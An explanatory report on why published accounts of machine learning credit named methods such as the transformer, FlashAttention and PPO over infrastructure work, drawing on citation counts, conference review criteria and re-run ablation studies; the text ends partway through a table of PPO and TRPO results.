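# Why the published history of machine learning credits named ideas over infrastructure work

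## Named ideas, infrastructure work and how credit is assigned

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its most prominent products are large language models, which generate text. Accounts of how these models came about tend to follow a sequence of methods with short names, such as the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to write out its intermediate steps. They give less space to the software that ran these methods, the machines underneath it and the people who kept both working. Some practitioners regard this as a distortion. The question affects forecasts as well as their reputations, because a forecaster who believes that past progress came from a few ideas will expect a different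 future from one who believes that it came from steady infrastructure work.

In this report, a named idea is a method that people know by a short name and usually trace to one paper. Infrastructure work is building and running the software, hardware clusters and data pipelines that people use to train and serve models.

### What it takes to train a large model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training software sets these values by repeating the same steps on one batch of text after another. It feeds the model a batch, compares the model's predictions with the actual text, works backwards to find which change in each parameter would reduce the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in that direction.

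*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer with training runs small enough to describe in full. The English–German data consisted of about 4.5 million sentence pairs, split into words and fragments of words called tokens. Each batch held roughly 25,000 tokens in each language. The smaller of the two models trained on one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once). Each batch took about 0.4 seconds, and the full run of 100,000 batches took twelve hours. The larger model took 300,000 batches and three and a half days. Its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the run, was about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP).

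Frontier laboratories, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the time, repeat this loop on clusters of many thousands of chips. At that size, each part of the loop becomes an engineering problem. Data pipelines have to collect, clean and check the text. Numerical kernels, the programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a GPU, have to keep the chip busy. Cluster operators schedule jobs, replace failed machines and save partial results so that one failure does not ruin the whole run. Once training ends, serving systems deliver the model to users. An overnight batch job needs high throughput, while a person waiting for a reply needs a fast answer.

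Distributed-training software shows how much infrastructure work can matter. A model whose parameters fill hundreds of gigabytes does not fit on one GPU, so engineers split its layers across several. Data pass through the layers in order, so with eight GPUs only one works at a time. Nagrecha (2021), in The Gradient's *Systems for Machine Learning*, describes how GPipe reduces this idle time by sending small batches through the layers one behind another, so that several GPUs can work at once. It runs up to five times faster on eight GPUs. The speedup is less than eightfold partly because the backward calculation cannot start until the last batch has finished the forward one. Engineers express such losses as utilisation, the share of a cluster's peak arithmetic capacity that goes into useful training operations. Raising utilisation from 20 to 40 per cent would halve the duration of a training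 run without changing the model.

Nagrecha takes his map of these components from a diagram in "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems", a 2015 paper by D. Sculley and colleagues, and points out how large data management is in it compared with the learning code. The diagram is an illustration, not a measurement, and it predates large language models. His own argument is more relevant to credit. Much of the systems work he describes adapts existing solutions from computer science. For example, checks on training data use format rules from databases, and GPipe uses instruction pipelining from processor design. Such work can be useful but look unoriginal to a reader looking for new ideas.

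### FlashAttention, which is both

The two categories are not opposites, and FlashAttention, a fast way of computing the transformer's central operation, shows why.

In a transformer, every token has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. Attention scores each query against every key, uses the softmax function to convert the scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. For a text of N tokens, the scores form an N × N table, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the size of the table. At 16,000 tokens, one table has 256 million entries.

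The speed of attention depends heavily on where the table of scores is stored. Nvidia's A100, a GPU of the period, has a large memory of 40 to 80 gigabytes that moves 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. It also has a small on-chip memory, 192 kilobytes for each of 108 processing units, with an estimated speed of about 19 terabytes per second. The standard implementation writes the table to the large memory, reads it back to compute the weights, then writes the weights out and reads those back too. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) found that this traffic affected how long attention took more than the arithmetic did. Its program loads small blocks of queries, keys and values into the fast memory, finishes the work there and never writes the table to the large memory.

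The obstacle is softmax, which divides by a sum over a whole row of the table and so appears to need the whole row at once. The program gets round this with two running quantities per row: the largest score so far, $m$, and the sum $\ell$ of the exponentials of the scores relative to that maximum. If one block yields $(m_1, \ell_1)$ and the next $(m_2, \ell_2)$, the combined values are

$$m = \max(m_1, m_2), \qquad \ell = e^{m_1 - m}\,\ell_1 + e^{m_2 - m}\,\ell_2,$$

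and the program rescales its partial output to match. Mathematically, the result is the same as that of standard attention, with no approximation. During training the backward calculation needs the table again, and the program recomputes it block by block instead of storing it.

That recomputation requires extra arithmetic. In a test on a medium-sized GPT-2 model, the operation count rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

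FlashAttention is both infrastructure work and a named idea. It produces the same output as standard attention and changes only the time and memory needed to compute it on particular hardware. Dao and colleagues call its two main ingredients "well-established techniques" and cite three earlier works for the rescaling of softmax. Yet a later survey, *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), and a study of numerical failures, *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025), both explain the block-wise method as FlashAttention and cite the 2022 paper for it.

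"Named idea" therefore describes how people refer to a piece of work, and "infrastructure" describes what the work does. Infrastructure that wins recognition tends to acquire a name and a paper. An observer may then count it among the ideas, which would make the neglect of infrastructure true by definition. To test fairly whether ideas crowd out infrastructure, researchers have to classify each work by its function before looking at its fame. The transformer also needs careful classification, because hardware shaped it. Vaswani and colleagues noted that their form of attention is much faster in practice than the main alternative because it can use highly optimised code for matrix multiplication.

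FlashAttention is also hard to classify as either scaling or a breakthrough, a distinction many forecasts rely on. Scaling means improving models by using more compute, data and parameters with broadly unchanged methods. A breakthrough is a new idea that makes possible a capability that scaling existing methods would not have reached. Dao and colleagues report the first transformer to beat chance on Path-X, a test of very long sequences, with 61.4 per cent accuracy, and they attribute the result solely to the longer sequences their program could handle. Whether that makes it a breakthrough depends on whether chips with more memory would soon have achieved the same result.

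### The channels of credit

Researchers gain recognition through several channels. A conference paper has passed review by other specialists. Researchers post preprints online without waiting for review, often to establish that they were first. A technical report, which a laboratory publishes about its own system without peer review, circulates in much the same way. Citations, the references that later papers make to earlier ones, are easy to count but hard to interpret. Author lists attach people to a work, sometimes with a note on who did what. Prize committees, and later the writers of popular histories, select among those people.

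Most of these channels start from a paper. Work that never becomes a paper can enter the record only through the author list of someone else's paper or a passing mention. *Democratizing Neural Machine Translation with OPUS-MT* (2022), which describes a large collection of translation models, calls the software frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow the "essential backbone" of most work in its area and acknowledges each with a footnote in that passage.

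### Three claims that need different evidence

Complaints about this arrangement often combine separate claims. Sochat (2024), in *Infrastructure Engineering*, argues that science has paid little attention to the people who build compilers, schedulers, containers and workflow tools, and she calls their role both missing and undervalued. Their work could receive little attention without being undervalued, because whether it is undervalued also depends on what it deserves.

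Whether infrastructure work gets less credit than ideas can be settled by counting citations, authorships, prizes or pages in histories for works of both kinds from the same period. The totals should also be divided by the number of people who share the credit. If a thousand engineers share as much credit as ten theorists, the two groups' totals are equal, but each engineer gets on average a hundredth as much as each theorist.

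The undervaluation claim is that infrastructure gets less credit than its causal contribution deserves. Citation counts can measure the credit, but measuring the contribution takes experiments. The usual method is an ablation, which removes or swaps one component of a system to measure what it contributed. Ideally, researchers would test both the old method and the new one on both the old software and the new. Few do, but even part of this experiment can produce startling results. For example, *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018) reports that an older recurrent network, given the newer modelling and training techniques, outperformed the transformer on two standard translation tasks.

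Even with good experiments, dividing credit is partly a matter of convention, because contributions multiply. Researchers often express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to match its benefit. If a new architecture is worth a factor of four and better software doubles the useful work a cluster performs, together they are worth a factor of eight. On a logarithmic scale, the architecture accounts for two thirds of that gain and the software for one third, but removing either would lose at least half of the combined gain. If both were indispensable, each could be credited with the whole gain. An essential component may also deserve only modest credit if several other teams were about to build the same thing.

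The choice of measure can also bias the result. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Because it counts operations, not hours, it does not capture a rise in utilisation. FlashAttention, which performs more operations in less time, would appear as no progress or a slight step back.

The inference claim is that the gap misleads people who infer causes from the record. Evidence for it has to show what readers conclude about the sources of progress, and whether they would revise that conclusion after seeing a fuller account. A lopsided record need not mislead readers who know that papers exist to report new methods and who correct for it. Someone who counted famous papers and forgot the growth in hardware could still be misled, even if the record gave every idea the praise it deserved.

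### The transformer and Tensor2Tensor

*Attention Is All You Need* is a good test case because it records who did what. A footnote on the first page says that the eight authors contributed equally and are listed in random order. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and started the effort to evaluate this idea. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first models. Noam Shazeer proposed the specific form of attention and the way of representing word positions. The footnote credits the other four largely with software and experiments. Niki Parmar built, tuned and evaluated "countless" variants of the model. Llion Jones tried further variants and was responsible for the initial codebase and efficient inference. Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez spent long days on Tensor2Tensor, a software library that replaced that codebase, "greatly improving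 results and massively accelerating our research".

So Vaswani and colleagues themselves credit infrastructure with part of the outcome, but they do not say how much it contributed or how. A better library might have improved the results through sounder training settings, or by letting the team try more variants in a week. The paper's reported scores hint at how much such factors can matter. The conference abstract reports a score of 41.1 for English–French translation on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and claims a lead of 0.7 over the best previous single model. The preprint reports 41.8, so the two versions differ by as much as the lead claimed in the first, although the footnote does not connect the difference with Tensor2Tensor.

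The following year, *Tensor2tensor For Neural Machine Translation* (Vaswani, Bengio and colleagues, 2018) described the library as containing the transformer's reference implementation. It has been cited far less than the transformer paper. In May 2026, AcademicInfluence.com's page *Lukas Kaiser* listed 56,317 citations for the transformer paper and 410 for the Tensor2Tensor paper, a ratio of about 137 to 1. In October 2025, Awesome LLM Papers, an online reading list, showed 61,944 and 332, a ratio of about 187 to 1.

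These are poor sources. Neither site dates its counts, which may be years old, and the first also credits Kaiser with a paper on overvoltages in electricity grids. The second site gives a higher figure for one paper and a lower figure for the other, so the two sites probably use different indexes. The counts still support a gap of about two orders of magnitude, but not an exact ratio.

Counting citations to the Tensor2Tensor paper also misses some of the credit owed to the library. *Design Challenges in Named Entity Transliteration* (2018), a study of converting names between scripts, ran its experiments on the library, linked to the code in a footnote and cited the 2017 paper for the method. *Why not be Versatile?* (2018), on translation software, cited the code repository directly. With citations like these, credit for an infrastructure project goes to the idea it implements, or to a web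 address that citation indexes may not track.

Tensor2Tensor's short life is a less sinister explanation for another part of the gap. *Neural Machine Translation* (2020), a review of the field, already listed it as deprecated, and *YANMTT* (2021) explained that development had stopped because attention had moved to a successor called Trax. The architecture remained in use through other libraries, so new users had reason to cite the 2017 paper but not the abandoned code. Some infrastructure work is heavily cited. The paper on TensorFlow, the framework beneath Tensor2Tensor, has 9,876 citations on the AcademicInfluence.com list, second only to the transformer paper among Kaiser's works.

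Credit for the people differs from credit for the works. Kaiser and Gomez co-wrote the famous paper, so they shared in its rewards. IQ.wiki's *Łukasz Kaiser* records that all eight authors received the 2024 NEC C&C Prize for their contributions to developing the transformer. But six of the Tensor2Tensor paper's thirteen authors are not on the 2017 author list, and any credit they earned for the library depends on the 2018 paper and its few hundred citations.

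The gap claim holds by a wide margin for this pair of papers. The undervaluation claim remains open, because the only evidence that the library improved the results is a sentence by colleagues who had reason to be generous to one another. The example is at most a warning about the inference claim, since a reader who knew the citation counts but not the footnote would have no reason to suspect that the software had helped.

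### Three positions in dispute

Some argue that the record gives ideas too much credit, because much of the gain people attribute to a famous method came from the engineering, tuning and compute introduced with it. They expect older methods to close much of the gap when given the same treatment.

Others reply that the named ideas deserve their credit because they determined what was worth building and remained in use after the software that first ran them was replaced. They accept that infrastructure was necessary but argue that any competent team with enough money would have built it.

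The remaining position is that frontier laboratories have become more secretive since about 2020 and now publish less about both ideas and infrastructure. If so, the balance between the two in recent papers reflects what companies choose to release more than what made their models better.

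## What conferences accept and what papers cite

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where other specialists review submissions and decide which to accept. If these reviewers prefer new methods to well-built systems, infrastructure work is at a disadvantage before anyone can cite it. If they treat the two alike, any gap in credit must arise later, when researchers choose what to cite.

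### How successful papers present themselves

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to measuring what the field values. It analyses 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). The papers date from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, a spread chosen to avoid capturing only a short-lived trend. The study uses conference papers because researchers write them to win over reviewers and, with little space, must choose what to emphasise. The merits a paper claims are therefore indirect evidence of what its authors expected reviewers to reward.

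The six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and marked every property that a sentence presented as desirable. They started from a short list of ethical principles and added other values as they found them. Ninety-six per cent of the papers promoted performance, 89 per cent generalisation (good results across a range of data or tasks), 88 per cent building on past work, 85 per cent quantitative evidence, 84 per cent efficiency and 77 per cent novelty.

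Novelty therefore ranked below efficiency, which much infrastructure work improves. This counts against the view that the field cares only about new ideas, but the efficiency category is broad. It includes speed, memory and training time, and also learning from less data or fewer labelled examples, which usually depends on the learning method rather than the software or hardware. Papers can also promote both values. If 84 papers out of 100 promote efficiency and 77 promote novelty, at least 61 promote both. Many of these papers probably presented a new method that also took little compute to run.

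For example, one sentence that Birhane and colleagues reproduce introduces IMPALA, a system for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), as a new agent that scales to thousands of machines. Running on thousands of machines is an infrastructure achievement, but the developers gave the system an acronym and presented it as new. Another sentence proposes "a novel method for the listwise approach, which we call ListMLE", both claiming novelty and naming the method.

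Most of the papers emphasised a new technical method or theoretical result. Very few authors promoted their work as applying an existing method in a new area. This matters for infrastructure because much of it adapts existing solutions, as GPipe did.

GPipe itself appears in another of the reproduced sentences, in which the EfficientNet paper reports that its image-recognition model, EfficientNet-B7, beats the best GPipe accuracy with 8.4 times fewer parameters and runs 6.1 times faster. The paper cites GPipe for the accuracy of a model trained with the software, not for the software's method of keeping GPUs busy. One sentence does not establish a pattern, but it does show that a paper can cite infrastructure work without crediting the infrastructure.

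Birhane and colleagues also looked at why authors value efficiency. Only 15 per cent of the papers that valued it also valued needing few resources. Many authors instead presented evidence that efficiency allowed larger models or datasets. The researchers object to this because it favours organisations that already have the most computing power. The finding also suggests that, well before the current generation of language models, researchers who wrote prominent papers understood efficiency as a way to scale.

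Pairs of annotators independently read 40 per cent of the papers in the study. They agreed on 87 per cent of their sentence-level judgements, but their agreement on which values a paper contained was only moderate, at 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on the overall ranking of values was stronger, at 0.80. The difference of seven percentage points between efficiency and novelty is too small to mean much, so it is safer to treat the two as about equally common.

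The researchers also left out the methods and results sections, where authors normally describe their hardware and software, so the study measures how much authors advertised their engineering rather than how much they did. The sample included only successful papers, and without rejected or little-cited ones for comparison, nobody can tell whether claiming novelty helped. A later study, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), extended this kind of analysis to other parts of computer science but left the relation between values and citations for future work.

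### Current instructions to reviewers

Review criteria are more direct evidence, at least of what conference organisers want. NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers to judge quality, clarity, significance and originality. Under its definition of originality, a paper does not need an entirely new method, and work that "demonstrates improved efficiency" is equally valuable. A team that made training faster with known techniques could cite this passage if a reviewer questioned the work's originality.

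ICML (2026) uses almost the same wording but mentions improved understanding where NeurIPS mentions efficiency and fairness. An engineer with a faster training system would therefore find it slightly harder to argue for originality there, which ICML reviewers score separately from one to four. The engineer could still do well on significance, because ICML tells reviewers to consider whether even modest improvements might have practical use and whether practitioners are likely to build on the work.

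The main change at NeurIPS this year, a requirement that authors choose one of five contribution types, does little for infrastructure work. The types are General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility and Negative Results, and NeurIPS (2026) says it introduced them to cultivate a wider diversity of papers. It tells reviewers not to penalise a theory paper for having no experiments, but gives systems work no equivalent protection. A paper on recovering from machine failures during a long training run would go under General, and its reviewers would have no special guidance on what makes such work good.

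Use-Inspired papers can combine existing methods in new ways, but the need they address must come from users outside the NeurIPS community, which rules out most tools that machine learning researchers build for one another. An engineer who finds that a celebrated method gives no advantage once the older one has equally good software might submit that result under Negative Results. Reviewers must then ask whether the finding contradicts a popular belief and whether deeper analysis supports it, so a plain report of a failed replication would not be enough.

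NeurIPS and ICML both invite papers on infrastructure. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) includes "SysML Infrastructure" in a list of 21 topics, without explaining the term. The 2025 call gave libraries, improved implementation and distributed solutions as examples. The new list drops the examples for other topics too, so the policy has probably not changed. ICML's topic for machine learning systems covers hardware, libraries and scalability.

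The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) breaks most clearly with the emphasis on novelty. Under its *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers judge whether convincing evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in clearly presented findings. They cannot reject a paper because its method is not novel enough, and the editors deliberately avoid the words "novel", "significant" and "impactful". A careful study of whether a published method works in other settings can qualify if other researchers can learn from it. TMLR still gives some papers labels such as "Featured" and "Outstanding", but it keeps that recognition separate from the decision to publish.

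All of this describes what organisers ask for, but reviewers may behave differently, particularly when they have many papers to read and can object to a lack of novelty in a single sentence. ICML publishes the reviews of accepted papers, and of rejected papers whose authors agree, so researchers could count how often reviewers complain about novelty in papers on systems and in papers on methods. The sample would be incomplete, since authors with the harshest reviews may be the least willing to release them.

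### Separate venues for systems work

Researchers who build computer systems also have their own conferences, including SOSP for operating systems and NSDI for networked systems. MLSys covers work that combines systems with machine learning. The topics described in MLSys (2026) cover nearly all infrastructure work, from compilers, storage and specialised hardware to data cleaning, monitoring and serving language models. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) has a separate section for open-source software. Under JMLR's reviewer guidelines, papers describing systems should make clear their contributions or the principles behind the system.

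Engineers who turn to these venues still face a demand for novelty. The main track at MLSys selects papers on "novelty, quality, interest, and impact", the same four criteria listed in its 2020 *Call for Submissions to the Conference on Systems and Machine Learning Foundation*. USENIX's *NSDI '27 Call for Papers* describes the traditional research track as one for "novel ideas with thorough evaluations". Systems specialists have no reason to look down on infrastructure, yet they apply much the same test as machine learning researchers. A preference for new ideas appears to be common across research publishing, and a team that combined known techniques into an unusually reliable cluster would have had difficulty publishing the work in either community.

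MLSys' *New in 2026* (2026) announces an exception, an industry track with "no requirement for novelty or new methods". Papers must describe a real system, whether running, planned or cancelled, and reviewers judge what others can learn from it. Submissions may name the company and its products but not the authors, and the system may rely on proprietary data. Accepting cancelled systems is unusual. An account of a failed design could save other teams months of work, but it has neither the new method nor the good result that reviewers ordinarily look for.

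The organisers list existing papers that would have suited the track, including those on BytePS, ByteDance's software for distributed training (2020); PyTorch 2, Meta's update of a widely used framework (2024); and DeepSeek's reflections on the hardware behind its V3 model (2025). Companies published all of these before the track existed, so the older criteria did not exclude every paper of this kind. The track excludes many people who maintain research software, because the first author and most co-authors must work in industry.

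The venues compare as follows.

| Venue and track | Role of novelty | Other criteria |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, main track | Part of originality; no new method needed | Quality, clarity, significance |
| ICML, main track | Part of originality; no new method needed | Soundness, presentation, significance |
| TMLR | No requirement for a novel method | Evidence for the claims, interest to some readers, clear communication |
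| MLSys, research track | Explicit criterion | Quality, interest, impact |
| MLSys, industry track | No requirement | Impact, technical quality, clarity, lessons from real systems |
| NSDI, research track | Expected | Thorough evaluation |

### How separation reduces visibility

Separate conferences can make infrastructure work less visible to machine learning researchers, even if everyone respects it. People tend to read the proceedings of the conferences they attend, and they cite what they have read. A researcher who follows NeurIPS may use a scheduler every day and never come across the NSDI paper that describes it. Reviewers are also more likely to ask for comparisons with work they know.

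The difference in size between machine learning and systems conferences makes this more important. *Computer Systems Research*, an opinion piece by Bagchi, a systems professor at Purdue University, compares conferences by h5-index, the largest number h such that h papers from the past five years have at least h citations each. CVPR, a computer vision conference, scores 299, while SOSP, a systems conference, scores 42. Bagchi also counts 16,479 submissions in a year to three machine learning and data-mining conferences, against 3,117 to a group of systems conferences. He calculates that the machine learning venues received 10.6 times as many submissions per conference. He refers to five systems conferences but names six, and the ratio is correct for six. With five, it would be 8.8.

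These h5-index figures depend heavily on how many papers each conference publishes. A conference with 200 papers in five years cannot score above 200, however often they are cited. The figures therefore do not show that the average systems paper is one-seventh as influential as the average vision paper.

A field's size alone does not raise the average number of citations per paper. Suppose a field publishes the same number of papers each year, and each cites 30 earlier papers from that field. The average paper will eventually receive 30 citations, whether the field produces 1,000 papers a year or 10,000. The average rises if the field is growing, as machine learning has very quickly, because there are then more papers giving citations than earlier papers to receive them. The most cited papers in a large field can also receive far more citations than those in a small one, since thousands of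 papers a year may cite a method that everyone adopts.

Citations from a large field can greatly raise the counts in a smaller one. Suppose that machine learning produces 10,000 papers a year and systems research 1,000. If each machine learning paper gave just one of its references to systems research, the average systems paper would gain ten citations. Systems papers therefore miss many citations when machine learning papers don't cite them, while a tool's paper can collect an enormous number if machine learning researchers know about it. Citations are likely to be very uneven as a result, with a few famous tools and a great many papers that only specialists know.

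Raw counts still affect careers. Bagchi argues that tenure committees, award committees and funding agencies routinely compare people across fields, and he wants them to adjust for the volume of publication in each field. He also wants conferences to give more weight to reports of practical experience, and MLSys has now done something close to this. He recalls colleagues dismissing systems research as "just engineering work", often from outside his field but sometimes from inside it. He presents his account as a personal one.

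He also promises to submit more of his work to highly visible conferences in other fields. If many systems researchers did the same, more infrastructure work would reach machine learning readers. It would also have to meet the expectations of machine learning reviewers, and authors would have a reason to present it as a named method.

### Papers and code as separate sources of credit

Building software can bring rewards other than citations. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, treats papers and code as products that bring their makers different kinds of credit. In universities, researchers gain credibility from their papers, which helps them to go on working and publishing. Code is often only a means to the next paper, which helps explain why other studies have found that academics maintain it badly and that it frequently does not run. In industry, an engineer can gain a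 reputation from the code itself, and the employer can earn money from it.

Houssard compared academic and industrial researchers using data from Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to the software behind them. He selected about 9,250 of its 130,000 entries, in four areas including computer vision and language processing. Both groups produced papers and code, but in very different ways. Teams that mixed the two had more success with both their papers and their code.

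That result is evidence against the idea that work on software must reduce recognition for research. It does not show that better software made the papers successful, because mixed teams may have had more computing power, or companies may have chosen academic partners who were already doing well.

Houssard's distinction also affects how to interpret a low citation count. An engineer whose library has thousands of users may have received plenty of credit through reputation, job offers and pay, but a historian who relies on citations will not see it. Infrastructure work could therefore get more credit within the profession than in the published history, though that history would still be an unreliable guide to what mattered.

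Papers with Code started from papers and added the software that went with them, so analyses of its database cannot include people who maintained a compiler or a cluster without publishing a paper.

### Why widely used software goes uncited

Even a well-known tool can go uncited when there is nothing obvious to cite. NCCL, Nvidia's library for moving data between GPUs, is essential to many large training runs but has no standard paper, so a mention of it is unlikely to count as a citation. Megatron-LM and ZeRO, which spread the training of a large model over many GPUs, are easier to cite because each has a name and a paper.

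Software also comes in layers, and users deal mostly with the top one. A researcher who writes a model in the framework PyTorch is often also using cuDNN, Nvidia's library of fast kernels for neural networks, and NCCL if there are several GPUs. Researchers tend to credit the software they chose, so they may cite PyTorch, but few also cite each library beneath it.

In methods sections, authors normally explain the choices that could affect their results. Someone who trains a model with Adam, a popular rule for adjusting parameters, will say so and cite the paper, because another rule might have produced a different model. They have less reason to discuss a faster kernel that produces essentially the same model in half the time. On this account, infrastructure loses citations because of the purpose of methods sections, whatever authors think of its importance.

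Robert Merton, a sociologist of science, called a related process "obliteration by incorporation". A contribution becomes so familiar that people use it without citing the original work, and eventually without knowing where it came from. Its citations then fall because it succeeded, so a work with few citations may be one that nobody found useful or one that everyone takes for granted.

Ideas also lose citations this way. Hardly anyone cites a source for gradient descent, the basic procedure for training a model. FlashAttention is a partial example, since later writers often credit it with techniques it took from earlier work. Merton's concept can therefore explain a gap between ideas and infrastructure only if infrastructure is incorporated faster or more completely. This is plausible, because a library can become part of another library and be completely hidden from users. But it is only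 an argument, and testing it would require comparing how often work is used with how often it is cited.

One such test would be to take a sample of papers with public code, list the libraries each program loads, and check whether the paper cites them. A researcher could then calculate how many citations each tool receives per hundred projects that use it, and do the same for optimisers and architectures. The comparison would still miss the lower layers of software, because cuDNN and NCCL do not usually appear in code that loads PyTorch. To count those, the researcher would need records of what ran on the machine.

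### Public tools and private clusters

The most popular frameworks are strong evidence against the claim that the field ignores infrastructure. On the AcademicInfluence.com list, the transformer paper had 137 times as many citations as Tensor2Tensor, but only about 5.7 times as many as the TensorFlow paper. Even allowing for the list's flaws, TensorFlow has not been neglected.

TensorFlow has everything that helps software earn citations. It is public, it has a name and a paper, and people use it directly. Users also have to choose between it and competitors such as PyTorch, which gives them a reason to mention it. Tensor2Tensor had most of these advantages, but for a much shorter time. The difference in credit may therefore be between public tools and the private work of operating clusters, rather than between ideas and infrastructure in general.

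Private work is unlikely to be cited, because citations come mostly from people who use or build on something. Nobody outside a company can adopt its internal scheduler or its operators' procedures for finding a faulty chip among thousands. Such work also fits poorly with ordinary peer review. NeurIPS and ICML both describe a superbly written paper as one that gives an expert enough information to reproduce its results, but few experts have a comparable cluster, and the company may not want to disclose the details.

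The industry track at MLSys could help get some infrastructure work published, since it accepts detailed measurements from production systems and doesn't require a new method. Employers still have to let their engineers write the paper. A neglected paper's citation count can be compared with those of other papers, but unpublished work, such as keeping a cluster running well for a year, has no count from which to estimate the missing credit.

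## What happens when published methods are re-run with equal engineering

Many papers lack the experiments that would show whether a method deserves credit for the reported improvement. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt list failure to identify the source of an improvement as one of the field's four bad habits. They argue that peer review favours technical novelty, so authors emphasise elaborate new models when the gain came from preparing the data, tuning hyperparameters or applying an existing method to a new task. Authors also propose several changes at once without ablations, although sometimes only one of them helped.

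In the 2018 preprint of *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt rely on examples, not counts, and say they do not attempt a balanced view. They agree with readers who might call the problems they describe self-correcting, but add that the correction happens through repeated debate about standards. Some researchers have contributed to that debate by re-running published methods on equal terms.

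Suppose a new method scores 80 with new code and careful tuning, and the older method's published score is 70. If another team gives the older method the same code, tuning and compute, and it scores 77, the new method accounts for only three of the ten points. The other seven came from the code, tuning and compute, although the new method's paper credited them to the idea.

"The same tuning" can mean two things, however. Tuning is the search for good hyperparameters, the values that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. Some studies use identical hyperparameters for every method, which takes little compute but favours whichever method those values suit. Others tune each method separately with equal effort, which is fairer but takes far more compute.

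### Older recurrent networks with better tuning

Lipton and Steinhardt's main example comes from *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017), which tuned three recurrent networks separately. Recurrent networks read text in order and carry a memory forward. The oldest of the three was the long short-term memory network (LSTM) of 1997. The other two were the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, a design found by automated search. All three had the same parameter budget. A tuning program adjusted six or seven hyperparameters for each design, which took thousands of trials.

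Melis and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of text, earlier papers had reported 69.0 for an LSTM, 65.4 for an RHN and 64.0 for NAS, at 24 to 28 million parameters. With thorough tuning and 24 million parameters each, the LSTM improved to 58.3, NAS to 59.7 and the RHN to 62.2, which moved the LSTM from last place to first. The researchers estimated that a difference of 1.0 was large enough to be reliable.

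The LSTM outperformed the RHN by a wider margin on a second dataset, Wikitext-2. On the third, Enwik8, the two tied, and neither matched the best published RHN result. The team had trained for only about a tenth as long as the RHN's developers, so the Enwik8 comparison is weak. The team also could not rule out that its setup favoured LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the RHN's developers had already tuned their own model well, which is almost unavoidable over months of development.

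Two published techniques also contributed to the LSTM's success. Variational dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight tying uses a single table of word vectors for both input and output. Without variational dropout, the best LSTM's perplexity rose to 64.5, and without weight tying it rose to 63.2, both worse than the tuned RHN. The earlier LSTM that scored 69.0 already had both techniques, so the improvement to 58.3 must have come from tuning and the details of the model's construction. But ideas still deserve some of the credit, including these less famous ones and the LSTM itself, a named idea that was already twenty years old.

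### PPO and the code around it

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues went further and separated a famous method from the code that came with it. They studied reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent receives numerical rewards for its actions. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and those that turned out worse less likely.

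The data come from the current policy, so they become a poor guide if one update changes the policy too much. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a method from 2015, therefore limits the statistical distance between the old and new policies. Enforcing this limit takes a costly calculation. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), published in 2017, replaces it with a simpler rule. Let $r$ be the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's, and let $A$ be the action's advantage, a measure of how much better it was than expected. PPO maximises the average of

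$$\min\big(r A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\ 1-\varepsilon,\ 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function holds $r$ between the two limits. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once a good action has become 20 per cent more likely, the agent gains nothing by making it more likely still. Researchers widely credited this clipping for PPO's better results.

Engstrom and colleagues found nine other changes in OpenAI's standard PPO code that the PPO paper mentioned barely or not at all. The code rescaled and clipped the rewards, normalised and clipped the observations, and restricted changes to the agent's estimates of future reward. It also capped the size of the gradients, used a particular weight initialisation and activation function, and sometimes lowered the learning rate during training. These "code-level optimizations", as the researchers call them, don't depend on clipping the ratio $r$, and people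 can use them with other methods.

The team first trained PPO agents with all 16 combinations of four of these changes, because it lacked the computing power to test every combination of all nine. It ran each combination five times at the best learning rate. Rescaling the rewards, setting the starting weights and lowering the learning rate all had large effects.

The next experiment tested each method with each kind of code, on three simulated bodies that learn to move. The table gives the average total reward from at least 80 agents per entry. It also includes a version of PPO that kept the extra code but dropped the clipping.

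| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with extra code | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without it | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with extra code | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without it | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with extra code, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

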